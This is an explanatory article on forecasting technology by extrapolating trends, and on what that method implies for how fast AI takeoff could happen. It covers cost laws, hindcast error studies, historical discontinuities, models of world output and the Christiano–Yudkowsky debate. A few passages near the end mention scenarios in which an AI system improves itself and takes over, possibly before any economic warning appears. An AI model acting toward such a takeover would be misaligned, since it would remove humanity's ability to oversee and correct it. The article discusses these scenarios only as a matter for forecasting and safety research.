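# Smooth trend extrapolation of technology metrics in AI takeoff forecasting

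## Statistical tests of technology forecasts

Smooth trend extrapolation forecasts a technology by assuming that some measure of it will keep improving at the same steady rate. This measure, called a technology metric, can be any number that tracks how good or how cheap the technology is, such as the price of a solar panel per watt, the number of transistors on a chip, or an AI system's score on a fixed set of problems. Many metrics improve by a roughly constant percentage each year for decades. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, they form a roughly straight line, which a forecaster can extend to predict future values.

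In AI forecasting, smooth trend extrapolation is relevant to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, with large effects on the world. A takeoff is continuous if each stage follows a slightly weaker one that had nearly as much impact. It is discontinuous if capability or impact jumps far above what earlier trends implied. Forecasters who expect a continuous takeoff often argue that other technologies have mostly progressed in small steps, so AI should pass through its most important stage in small steps too. A continuous takeoff can still be very fast, and neither continuity nor speed is enough to determine whether the outcome is safe.

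A forecaster can extend a straight trend line without knowing why it is straight. Each year's change in a metric combines the effects of many inventions, budgets and setbacks, and the total may be steadier than any one of them. Several groups of researchers have tested whether it is steady enough to forecast with, using data on dozens of technologies, nearly always their costs.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

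Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double about every two years, which is growth of about 40% a year. Other researchers then found similar exponentials in hard drives, whose performance depends on different physics, and slower ones in products that have nothing to do with computing. The generalised Moore's law is the hypothesis that a technology's unit cost (the inflation-adjusted cost of one transistor, say, or one kilowatt-hour) falls exponentially with time:

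y = B e^(−at)

Here y is the unit cost, t the time in years, B a constant and a the yearly rate of decline. Time is the only variable on the right-hand side, so the predicted cost does not depend on how much anyone builds or spends on research.

Theodore Wright had proposed a different driver in 1936, in a study of the cost of airplanes. Under Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production x, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

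y = B x^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production, x, multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, that factor is 0.80, so each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. The usual interpretation is learning by doing, meaning that a firm gets better at making a product as it makes more of it. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), McNerney, Farmer and Trancik mention the Ford Model T, whose cost followed Wright's law quite well until Ford switched to better and more expensive cars.

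The two laws look like rival theories of progress, one driven by the calendar and the other by the factory. In practice they are hard to tell apart, for a reason that Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production itself grows exponentially, x = A e^(gt). Then t = ln(x/A)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

y = B (x/A)^(−a/g)

which is Wright's law with the exponent w = a/g. Take a cost that falls at a rate of 0.10 a year and cumulative production that grows at 0.31 a year. The exponent is 0.10/0.31, or 0.32, the 20% per doubling of the example above. (These are logarithmic rates. In ordinary percentages they come to a fall of about 9.5% and growth of about 36% a year.) As long as production keeps growing at a constant rate, any data that fit one law fit the other.

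### Hindcasting six laws

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran the first large statistical comparison in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They used all the data they could find in which the unit kept its function throughout the period and no year was missing.

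They tested six formulas against these data. Four were Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, and Goddard's law, in which cost depends on the current year's production (pure economies of scale). The other two were hybrids. One, by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, combines annual and cumulative production, and the other, by the economist William Nordhaus, combines cumulative production and time.

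Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means applying a forecasting method to past data as if the later data were unknown. They picked a year, fitted each formula to the data before it, forecast every later year in the series, and compared the forecasts with what had happened. They then repeated this with other starting years. Nordhaus's formula overfitted, matching the past data well but forecasting so badly that they removed it. The other five formulas produced 37,745 forecast errors to analyse.

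Each error is a difference of base-10 logarithms, so an error of 0.5 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of about three. The square root of this error grew linearly with lead time, the number of years ahead that a forecast reaches. It started between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the formula, and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. In the middle of those ranges, a typical forecast is off by about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years, and a factor of three after twenty.

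Wright's law produced the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two were about equally accurate at short lead times, but the errors of Moore's law grew slightly faster at longer ones, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Wright's law should have a small advantage when production does not grow at an exactly constant rate, because cumulative production then provides some information beyond the date. The test also favored Wright's law by using actual later production figures in the hindcasts. Wright's law needs these figures to predict cost, and a real forecaster would have had to guess them.

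Forecast errors depended much less on the formula than on the technology. Even at the extremes of the ranges above, the best and worst formulas are off by factors of about 1.4 and 1.7 after ten years. Technologies differed by roughly ten times as much as formulas did on the scale that Nagy and colleagues used. With an average starting error, the technology whose errors grew most slowly would be about 16% off after ten years, while the one whose errors grew fastest would be off by a factor of more than two. Beer, sodium, sugar and aluminium were among the most predictable. This is a problem for AI forecasters, because it is easier to pick a good formula than to know in advance how predictable a technology will be.

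In the same paper, Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. *U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System and Energy Storage Cost Benchmark* (Feldman, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2021) puts the American cost in early 2020 at 13.5 cents under average sunshine and without the tax credit, ranging from 11.0 cents in sunnier places to 14.5 cents in cloudier ones. *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2020*, a survey by the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives a range of 5.5 to 23.6 cents for household systems in Australia, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. The central forecast was therefore near the low end of the international range and about half the American figure.

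The comparison is loose because sunshine, interest rates and installation costs vary from place to place, and 13.5 cents in 2018 dollars would be somewhat less in 2009 dollars. Large solar plants came closer to the forecast. The rule of thumb that Nagy and colleagues used implies that industrial systems would have cost about 4 cents if household solar had reached 6. New utility-scale plants cost 4.7 cents in the United States, according to Feldman and colleagues, and 5.7 cents on average worldwide, according to IRENA. The world average had fallen to 4.3 cents by 2024 (IRENA 2025). The forecast was too optimistic, by about a factor of two for American rooftops. That is a large error for an investor, but it is about what Nagy and colleagues expected from their hindcasts for a forecast eleven years ahead.

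The forecast missed partly because it started from the fitted trend line, which ran below the latest prices. Material costs had pushed solar prices above their long-run trend just before 2009, so the forecast began with a sudden drop that had no basis in the market.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, dealt with this by starting every forecast from the latest cost. Behind that choice lies a different picture of how costs move. A fitted trend line works like a rail: after a bad year the cost is expected back on the line. Farmer and Lafond assumed no rail. If y now stands for the natural logarithm of the cost, their model is

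y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock n(t) is a random departure from that average, and its typical size K is called the volatility. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. Suppose a shortage makes solar panels 15% more expensive one year. In the rail model, the increase disappears the next year, but in the random walk, the price falls at the usual pace from its new, higher level, so the shock has a permanent effect. Each later year adds another shock, and their effects accumulate.

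To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest value and adds τ times the estimated drift, which is simply the average of the last m yearly changes. Two things can go wrong:

- Future shocks accumulate. Each has variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of them contribute τK².
- The estimated drift is itself slightly wrong. An average of m changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies that error by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so the contribution is K²τ²/m.

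Past shocks cause the error in the drift and future shocks cause the rest, so the two contributions are independent and one can add them:

expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The terms are equal when τ = m. When the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record, error in the estimated trend is therefore a larger source of forecast error than random shocks during the forecast period.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only five past changes, which allowed them to make 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them with lead times of twenty years or less. They divided each error by the technology's volatility so that they could compare errors across technologies as different as milk and transistors. The squared errors grew with lead time in the pattern the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as it predicts.

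The likely reason is autocorrelation. Good years tend to follow good years and bad years bad ones, so shocks cancel out less often than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. The expected squared error then becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

With θ = 0.63, the corrected formula matched the observed errors at nearly all lead times up to twenty years. For long histories and long lead times, the correction multiplies the simple formula by about 1.9. However, Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it made the formula fit the errors. When they estimated θ from the individual series and averaged, they got 0.25, and their tests rejected that value. The higher value may be compensating for other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time. It is still the better value for describing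 how wrong such forecasts have been.

Over 37 yearly changes, the natural logarithm of transistor cost had a drift of −0.50 a year and a volatility of 0.24. The central forecast ten years ahead is therefore a fall of 5 in the logarithm, which makes a transistor 148 times cheaper. The simple formula gives a standard deviation of 0.24 × √(10 + 100/37), or 0.86, which is a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. With only five past changes, the factor would be about 3.7, and even that understates the uncertainty, because five changes are too few to estimate the volatility reliably. With all 37 changes and the autocorrelation value of 0.63, the factor is about 3.2. A cautious forecaster would therefore expect transistors to become between 47 and 470 times cheaper, with about one chance in three of an outcome outside that range.

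This range is less wide than it sounds, because transistors get 1.65 times cheaper every year, and at that pace a factor of 3.2 is a little over two years of ordinary progress.

When Farmer and Lafond used more past data, up to sixteen yearly changes, forecast errors shrank about as much as they should if each technology's drift were constant. If drifts had varied a great deal over time, older data would have made the forecasts worse. But at lead times beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to show this. Some trends in the data did change, and the error estimates include the effect of those changes.

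In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) applied the method to Wright's law, using 51 of the same technologies. They treated future production as known and again found that the two laws forecast about equally well and overshot together. They also explained why it is so hard to show that one law forecasts better than the other. Cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out fluctuations in yearly production. If production grows at a rate of 0.10 a year, the growth of the total fluctuates less than a quarter as much as the growth of production. Even in an industry with booms and slumps, cumulative production therefore stays close to a pure exponential, the condition under which Sahal's identity holds.

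Lafond and colleagues are also wary of the well-known 20% cost reduction per doubling of cumulative production, and regard the early studies behind it as almost surely a biased sample. In their own data, the reduction ranges from about 5% for Danish wind turbines to about 86% for cars, with transistors at about 44%. The two highest values are for cars and milk, whose cumulative production grew so slowly that a doubling would take decades.

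Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up. Nagy and colleagues give the example of a jump in the growth of solar manufacturing, after which costs would fall faster under Wright's law but continue falling at the same rate under Moore's law. Their database contained too few such cases to decide between the laws. This gap is a problem for the argument about takeoff, because many takeoff scenarios involve a sharp change in the rate at which people, or AI systems, put work into AI. It is also unclear whether production causes the fall in cost at all, since lower prices raise demand and may therefore cause some of the growth in production.

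### Later tests on energy technologies

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied the random-walk version of Wright's law to solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). They made forecasts from a series of past dates, using the deployment figures later observed. For solar, wind and batteries, most of the actual costs fell inside the 95% ranges. For electrolysers, the record was short and volatile, the forecasts were poorer, and the ranges were correspondingly wide.

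The paper also examines projections from nine teams that build large energy-economy models of the kind used to inform climate policy. The teams had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Many such models set a minimum cost, and real costs have repeatedly fallen below these minimums. The projections depended on policy assumptions, and the teams did not present them as forecasts, so comparing them with trend extrapolation is not entirely fair. Still, a simple trend line would have had a much smaller error, even though the modellers knew the energy system in detail.

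Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, tested experts' predictions and forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The trend-based forecasts had medians closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Farmer and Lafond had found that trend forecasts slightly overestimated progress at long lead times, so there is no general rule for which way to correct a trend line.

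### What the tests leave out

All of these tests concern unit cost, not what a technology can do or its effect on the world. A technology's importance can change abruptly even when its cost changes smoothly. Farmer and Lafond give an example in which solar panels start out three times as expensive as a rival whose cost stays flat. If the cost of solar falls by a steady 10% a year, it matches the rival's after about eleven years. Buyers then have a reason to switch, though the cost curve is as smooth that year as in any other. Takeoff forecasts are about capability and impact, so they need a further argument that smooth change in one quantity implies smooth change in another.

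The sample also includes only technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize, cane sugar and nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They judged improvement over each complete series, including the years used to test the hindcasts, so a forecaster at the time could not have made the same selection. Way and colleagues report that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The tests show that a technology that improves over its whole record does so fairly steadily. They are less informative about whether a young technology will improve in this way. This is less of a concern for AI, which is improving fast at present, than for an untried invention.

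The tests are also limited by short records, since most of the series cover about twenty years or less. Nagy and colleagues note that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over longer spans, so Moore's law may be a good approximation only for a few decades at a time. Production often follows an S-curve that flattens as a market fills up.

Across the 53 technologies, volatility rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, so the level of a faster-improving metric is harder to forecast. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology, had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83 over only twelve yearly changes. By the simple formula, a ten-year forecast of its cost has a one-standard-deviation error of a factor of about 35. For milk production, which improved by 2% a year, the error is about 8%. Both errors equal about four years of progress. A forecast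 for a very fast technology can therefore miss a metric's level in a given year by a large factor, but miss the date it reaches a given level by only a few years.

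## Historical records of jumps and changes of growth rate

Hindcasts show how far trend forecasts usually miss, but most hindcasts so far have been about cost. To judge whether takeoff will be continuous, a forecaster also needs to know how often technologies leap far above their trends, in performance as well as price. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years searching the historical record for such leaps.

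### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump in a metric by how many years early it came, compared with the past trend. Suppose a metric had been growing by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and an invention now raises it to 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the new value came 95 years early, which AI Impacts calls a 95-year discontinuity.

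The group counted discontinuities of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a discontinuity robust when the researchers judged the earlier trend regular enough that the new value clearly broke with it. The 21 case studies covered 38 trends, of which 20 had a discontinuity of at least ten years and 15 had a large one. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust.

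Nuclear weapons were one of the ten discontinuities. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half to about twice the strength of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists several possible reasons, including newly discovered physics, a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass of material. However, nuclear weapons were not clearly an advance in explosive energy per dollar. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a discontinuous takeoff, also draws on the case of nuclear weapons.

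Whether the first transatlantic telegraph cable counts as a discontinuity depends on the message length used in the metric. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The first cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. For a 140-character message, this was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

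The oldest of the ten events is a jump in the record height for a structure, which had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Around 2650 BC, the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, 62.5 metres tall, and four more pyramids raised the record to 146.5 metres within about a century.

Some famous advances produced no discontinuity of even ten years relative to the previous trend. The rating of the best chess program rose so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 result stands out for being just four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to deep learning, was only a few years ahead of earlier entries, though the contest had just two years of earlier results for comparison. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which fell fastest slightly before the drug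 was in wide use. Its main advantage over the previous treatment was that it was much less unpleasant.

The two AI cases are weaker evidence for a continuous takeoff than they seem, because a year of progress is a much bigger step in a fast field than in a slow one. At the pace Farmer and Lafond measured for transistors, an overnight hundredfold fall in price would have been a discontinuity of only nine years, too small for AI Impacts to count. Similarly, an AI developer could get several years ahead of its rivals, which might matter a great deal, without producing a discontinuity by this measure.

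### Which metrics jump

Sixteen of the 38 metrics were what AI Impacts calls product features, meaning properties that people value in a product but that are not its main purpose, such as a ship's size or a building's height. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Metrics closer to the purpose of a whole activity had fewer discontinuities.

One likely reason is that a single patron can push a feature far beyond what is useful. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship, the *Great Eastern*, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. AI developers compete hard to make their systems generally useful, so this kind of jump seems less likely for the capabilities that matter most. But Grace leaves open whether trends jump less when more people work directly on improving them.

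Thresholds are a more worrying source of jumps. Four of the ten large, robust events involved the speed of getting something across the Atlantic, and the aeroplane shows how a threshold can cause such a jump. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. But aircraft could not fly the necessary 1,600 miles, so their increasing speed did not affect the record until 1919, when a modified bomber crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Gradual progress in two metrics, speed and range, had produced a discontinuity of about 350 years in a third, the speed of Atlantic crossings.

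Forecasters could have anticipated this jump from trends in aircraft speed and range, but not from crossing times alone. Similarly, if an AI system can do a job unsupervised only once its error rate falls below some level, its economic value could jump while its error rate falls smoothly.

Jumps also tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new family of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should not assume, as in the random walk with drift, that the old slope will resume from the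 new level.

### How common jumps are

Large, robust discontinuities appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound for trends in general, because its researchers started with inventions that they or others suspected of causing a jump and then looked for metrics that might show it. The bound is not strict because some records were short and may have missed jumps outside the period they covered.

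A separate estimate avoids this selection by starting from 50 technologies in a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Its author read about each one and judged that 12 of them (24%) had undergone a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of those 12, or 8% of the full list, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. Both figures depend on one person's judgment, and they count whole technologies, each of which has many metrics that might jump. Large jumps are uncommon under both approaches, but not extremely rare.

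Large, robust discontinuities were rare in AI Impacts' trends, occurring at an average rate of about 0.1% a year. That average includes long periods in which little was happening, so it may be too low for a field as active as AI.

### How the assumed curve creates or removes jumps

All these counts depend on how the researchers expected each trend to continue. AI Impacts normally assumed that a trend was linear or exponential. On that assumption, the cargo capacity of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities between 1637 and 1876. But the record also fits a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate rises with size until the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Relative to that curve, the record has no discontinuities. If civilian ships followed the same curve, the jump made by the *Great Eastern* falls from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13.

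The hyperbola removes the jumps by rising so steeply that it implies infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. Grace estimates that about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. A curve can therefore fit past data without any jumps and still be a very poor forecast.

### World output: separate modes or one accelerating curve

The same ambiguity affects the longest record, world output. Economists have estimated it back to the Stone Age, mostly by multiplying guesses about population by a near-subsistence income. Growth has clearly sped up over that time, but researchers disagree about whether it did so in a few steps or continuously.

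Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the record as a series of steps. In this account, the economy grows at a steady percentage rate for a very long time, until a much faster way of growing overtakes the old one. Hanson first added several exponential curves together, then combined them with a formula that lets each transition be sharp or gradual:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

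Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes. When a is 1, C is their sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and a smaller a makes it more gradual. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hunting and farming competed for land and labor, while farming and industry helped each other grow.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, adjustable transitions |
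|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Intermediate | 58 years | none needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the last column, growth was about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If another transition sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The abstract of a later version of Hanson's paper gives a doubling time of days rather than weeks. Hanson calculated that even if the transition were as gradual as the industrial one, the world economy could go within six years from a barely noticeable acceleration to more growth than in all earlier history.

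This forecast is based on only two transitions, and it has so far overestimated growth. Under Hanson's formula, world output should have grown by more than 5% a year in the early 21st century, as its doubling time approached six years. Instead, it doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.7% a year.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, instead fits a single accelerating curve. Leaving out random shocks, the growth rate of output y depends on its level:

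growth rate = s y^B

When B is zero, growth is exponential. When B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, for instance because more people have more ideas that everyone can use. In the technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before (2^(−0.55)). If the last doubling took 19 years, the next would take 13 and the one after that 9, and the infinite series of future doublings would take only about 41 years in total.

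When Roodman's model includes random shocks and starts from 2019 output, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman does not expect infinite output and reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, partly as a joke, predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

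Roodman also compared each output figure with a forecast made only from earlier data. If the model were right, the figures would be spread evenly across the forecast percentiles. Instead, the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. So the industrial revolution was more abrupt, and recent growth slower, than the smooth curve predicts.

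Growth theory offers an explanation for the recent shortfall. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* says that the most plausible models have diminishing returns to research, so growth speeds up only if higher output leads to more people, who then produce more ideas. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that machines able to replace human labor might remove this limit. On that view, growth would accelerate again only if AI could do most of the work people do, including research, and the historical curve cannot show whether or when that will happen.

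The data may not be good enough to choose between steps and a smooth curve. Hanson found an average error of 10% for a hyperbola and less than 2% for separate growth modes, but the separate modes have more adjustable parameters. The population estimate for 1 AD could well be off by a factor of 1.5, which would substantially change the estimated growth rates before and after that date.

### Precedents for a sudden doubling

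Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that does not require choosing a curve. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling in four years or less before the first one-year doubling begins. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same ratio to the past, looking for times when output doubled in n years without first having doubled in 4n years or less.

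The search found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also appears to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the time farming began, without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. The estimates for these periods are sparse, and the earlier case is less certain. Growth sped up enormously in the industrial revolution, but intermediate doublings came first, so it counts as slow by this test.

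A takeoff can pass the test for being slow and still be extremely fast. On Roodman's curve without shocks, output heads towards infinity, but the takeoff counts as slow because a doubling that takes about a year and a half comes before the one-year doubling.

### Looking for an acceleration under way

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that such an acceleration has begun. If machines are replacing labor across the economy, capital should receive a growing share of income, computers and software should make up a growing share of capital, and productivity should grow faster. Nordhaus proposed six such tests. In an earlier draft, which defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year, four tests were negative or ambiguous. The other two, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital, were weakly positive, but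 at their current pace those shares would take a century or more to reach the required level.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of these tests and adds nine indicators. In July 2026, six of the twelve were neutral, including the growth of output and productivity. Four gave mild evidence of a transformation, and two gave strong evidence: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets. The lab sees no decisive evidence so far. It compares each indicator with a baseline that stays flat after 2010, so a long-running rise can count as strong evidence simply by continuing, and both strong indicators are continuing such a rise.

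These tests can detect a takeoff only once it affects the economy. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could take over before economic growth speeds up, in which case output figures would give no warning.

### S-curves and the law of accelerating returns

Trends can also break downward. After the last of the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Many technologies slow more gradually, along an S-curve that rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens as it nears a limit. The standard formula is

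y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where L is the limit, r the initial growth rate and t₀ the date at which y reaches half the limit. The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − y/L). At 1% of the limit, growth is still 99% of its initial rate, and at 10% it is still 90%. Noisy early data therefore cannot show where the limit is, or even that there is one. Sometimes the limit belongs to the metric rather than the technology: an AI system cannot score more than 100% on a test, however much it improves.

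The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves but argues that successive technologies together form one accelerating trend. Under his "law of accelerating returns", a technology that nears its limit creates pressure for a replacement, whose own S-curve begins where the old one flattens. In computing, his sequence runs from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extends the trend to a singularity in 2045.

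Some of AI Impacts' cases fit this picture. Telecommunications performance, measured as capacity times distance, had no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015, although the technology changed several times. But a replacement does not always arrive when the old technology flattens, as the long gap after the pyramids shows. The wider economy has also not followed Kurzweil's trend so far. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* cites his prediction that by 2040 the debts of 2005 would look tiny compared with the wealth to come. More than halfway through that period, output growth is still near its historical average, according to the Stanford indicators.

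Kurzweil also applied the law to history as a whole, with a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the computer in which the gaps shrink towards the present. According to Roodman, François Meyer had found similar acceleration in 1947 using four dates, 4500 BC, 550 BC, 1100 and 1750. Critics object that Kurzweil chose his milestones. He replied with fifteen lists drawn from other sources, which answers the charge that he picked events to suit his case. But the lists may all share a bias, since people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Someone who lists turning points from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago will find that each gap is half the one before. A chronicler in 1500 who spaced turning points in the same way, counting back from 1500, would have found history accelerating towards that year.

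## The argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Forecasters who agree about the historical record can still disagree about what it implies for AI. The best-known disagreement is between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who had already debated takeoff with Hanson in 2008. Christiano argued for continuity in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. In September 2021, the two debated the essay in a long online exchange, which began with Yudkowsky's comments on each part of it.

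Whether takeoff is continuous affects how people should prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that if it is, researchers can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments will have some warning. If takeoff is discontinuous, researchers must work out how to control very powerful AI before they have any to experiment on.

### A slightly worse version comes first

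Christiano's argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- When many people are trying to build something, someone usually builds a slightly worse version first, because that is easier.
- A slightly worse AGI would have almost as much impact as a better one.
- So before AI has its largest effects on the world, weaker AI will have effects nearly as large.

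This led him to the test described earlier, a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. He gave the prediction about a 30% chance of failing.

In a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano considered a simple case in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose that human output stays at 1 while AI output triples every year:

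| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.012 | 1.012 | |
| −3 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 2.4% |
| −2 | 0.111 | 1.111 | 7.1% |
| −1 | 0.333 | 1.333 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output grows by a factor of 1.98 in the four years to year 0, then doubles in the next year. This falls just short of Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, but if human output also grew by 3% a year, the four-year factor would be about 2.2 and the takeoff would pass. Four years before the first one-year doubling, AI would account for only about 1% of output.

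The result depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. If it quadrupled every year, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI output was only half of human output, and total output would have grown by 50% in the previous four years. Christiano thought the output of general AI systems was already more than tripling each year. He expected several things to slow the takeoff: people and AI would still need each other for some work, research would need more computers as well as more labor, and investment could not keep rising so quickly. Even so, he increased his probability of a failed test to 40–50%. Most of that was for scenarios close to the boundary, and he gave less than 10% to much more abrupt takeoffs. A forecaster can therefore think it quite likely that takeoff will be "fast" by this test without expecting a great jump.

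### Similar technology, different impact

Yudkowsky rejects the premise about impact, arguing that an earlier system might contain 95% of a later one's technology but have less than a tenth of its effect. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, added only a little to existing AI methods, but he thinks it broke the trend in Go-playing strength. Similarly, no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions.

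Christiano replied that his claim is about what earlier systems can do, regardless of how much technology they share with later ones. He argued that if an AI system could improve itself enough to take over in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month and would have taken over first. He thought AlphaGo's lead amounted to a few years of progress and arose because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars by the time of AGI, leaving few easy gains for a newcomer. He considered Bitcoin small even compared with the AI of 2021.

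Yudkowsky answered that breakthroughs often happen outside the areas that receive the most investment. The Wright brothers' spending was a tiny part of what the world spent on transport, and few companies were trying to build anything like AlphaGo, though many were investing in software. Total spending on AI therefore matters less here than the number of well-funded groups following the approach that works. Christiano's premise is much more likely to hold if several developers reach similar abilities by similar methods than if one of them has an idea the others have missed.

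### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main precedent is human evolution. Human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains, but only humans build nuclear power plants. Natural selection favored skills such as making hand axes and outwitting rivals, and the brains it produced could also do physics and engineering. Astral Codex Ten notes that the seven million years separating humans from chimpanzee-like ancestors are a small part of 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of AI's history up to 2021 would be about one year, though the blog calls this comparison very forced.

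Christiano accepts that this was an abrupt change, but says that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than useful technology, so it could leave a simple route to science unexplored for millions of years. AI developers want their systems to be useful and would take such a route as soon as they found it. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates this reply into the claim that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had always selected for the ability to build up culture, and the claim that developers will keep selecting for whatever makes AI more capable.

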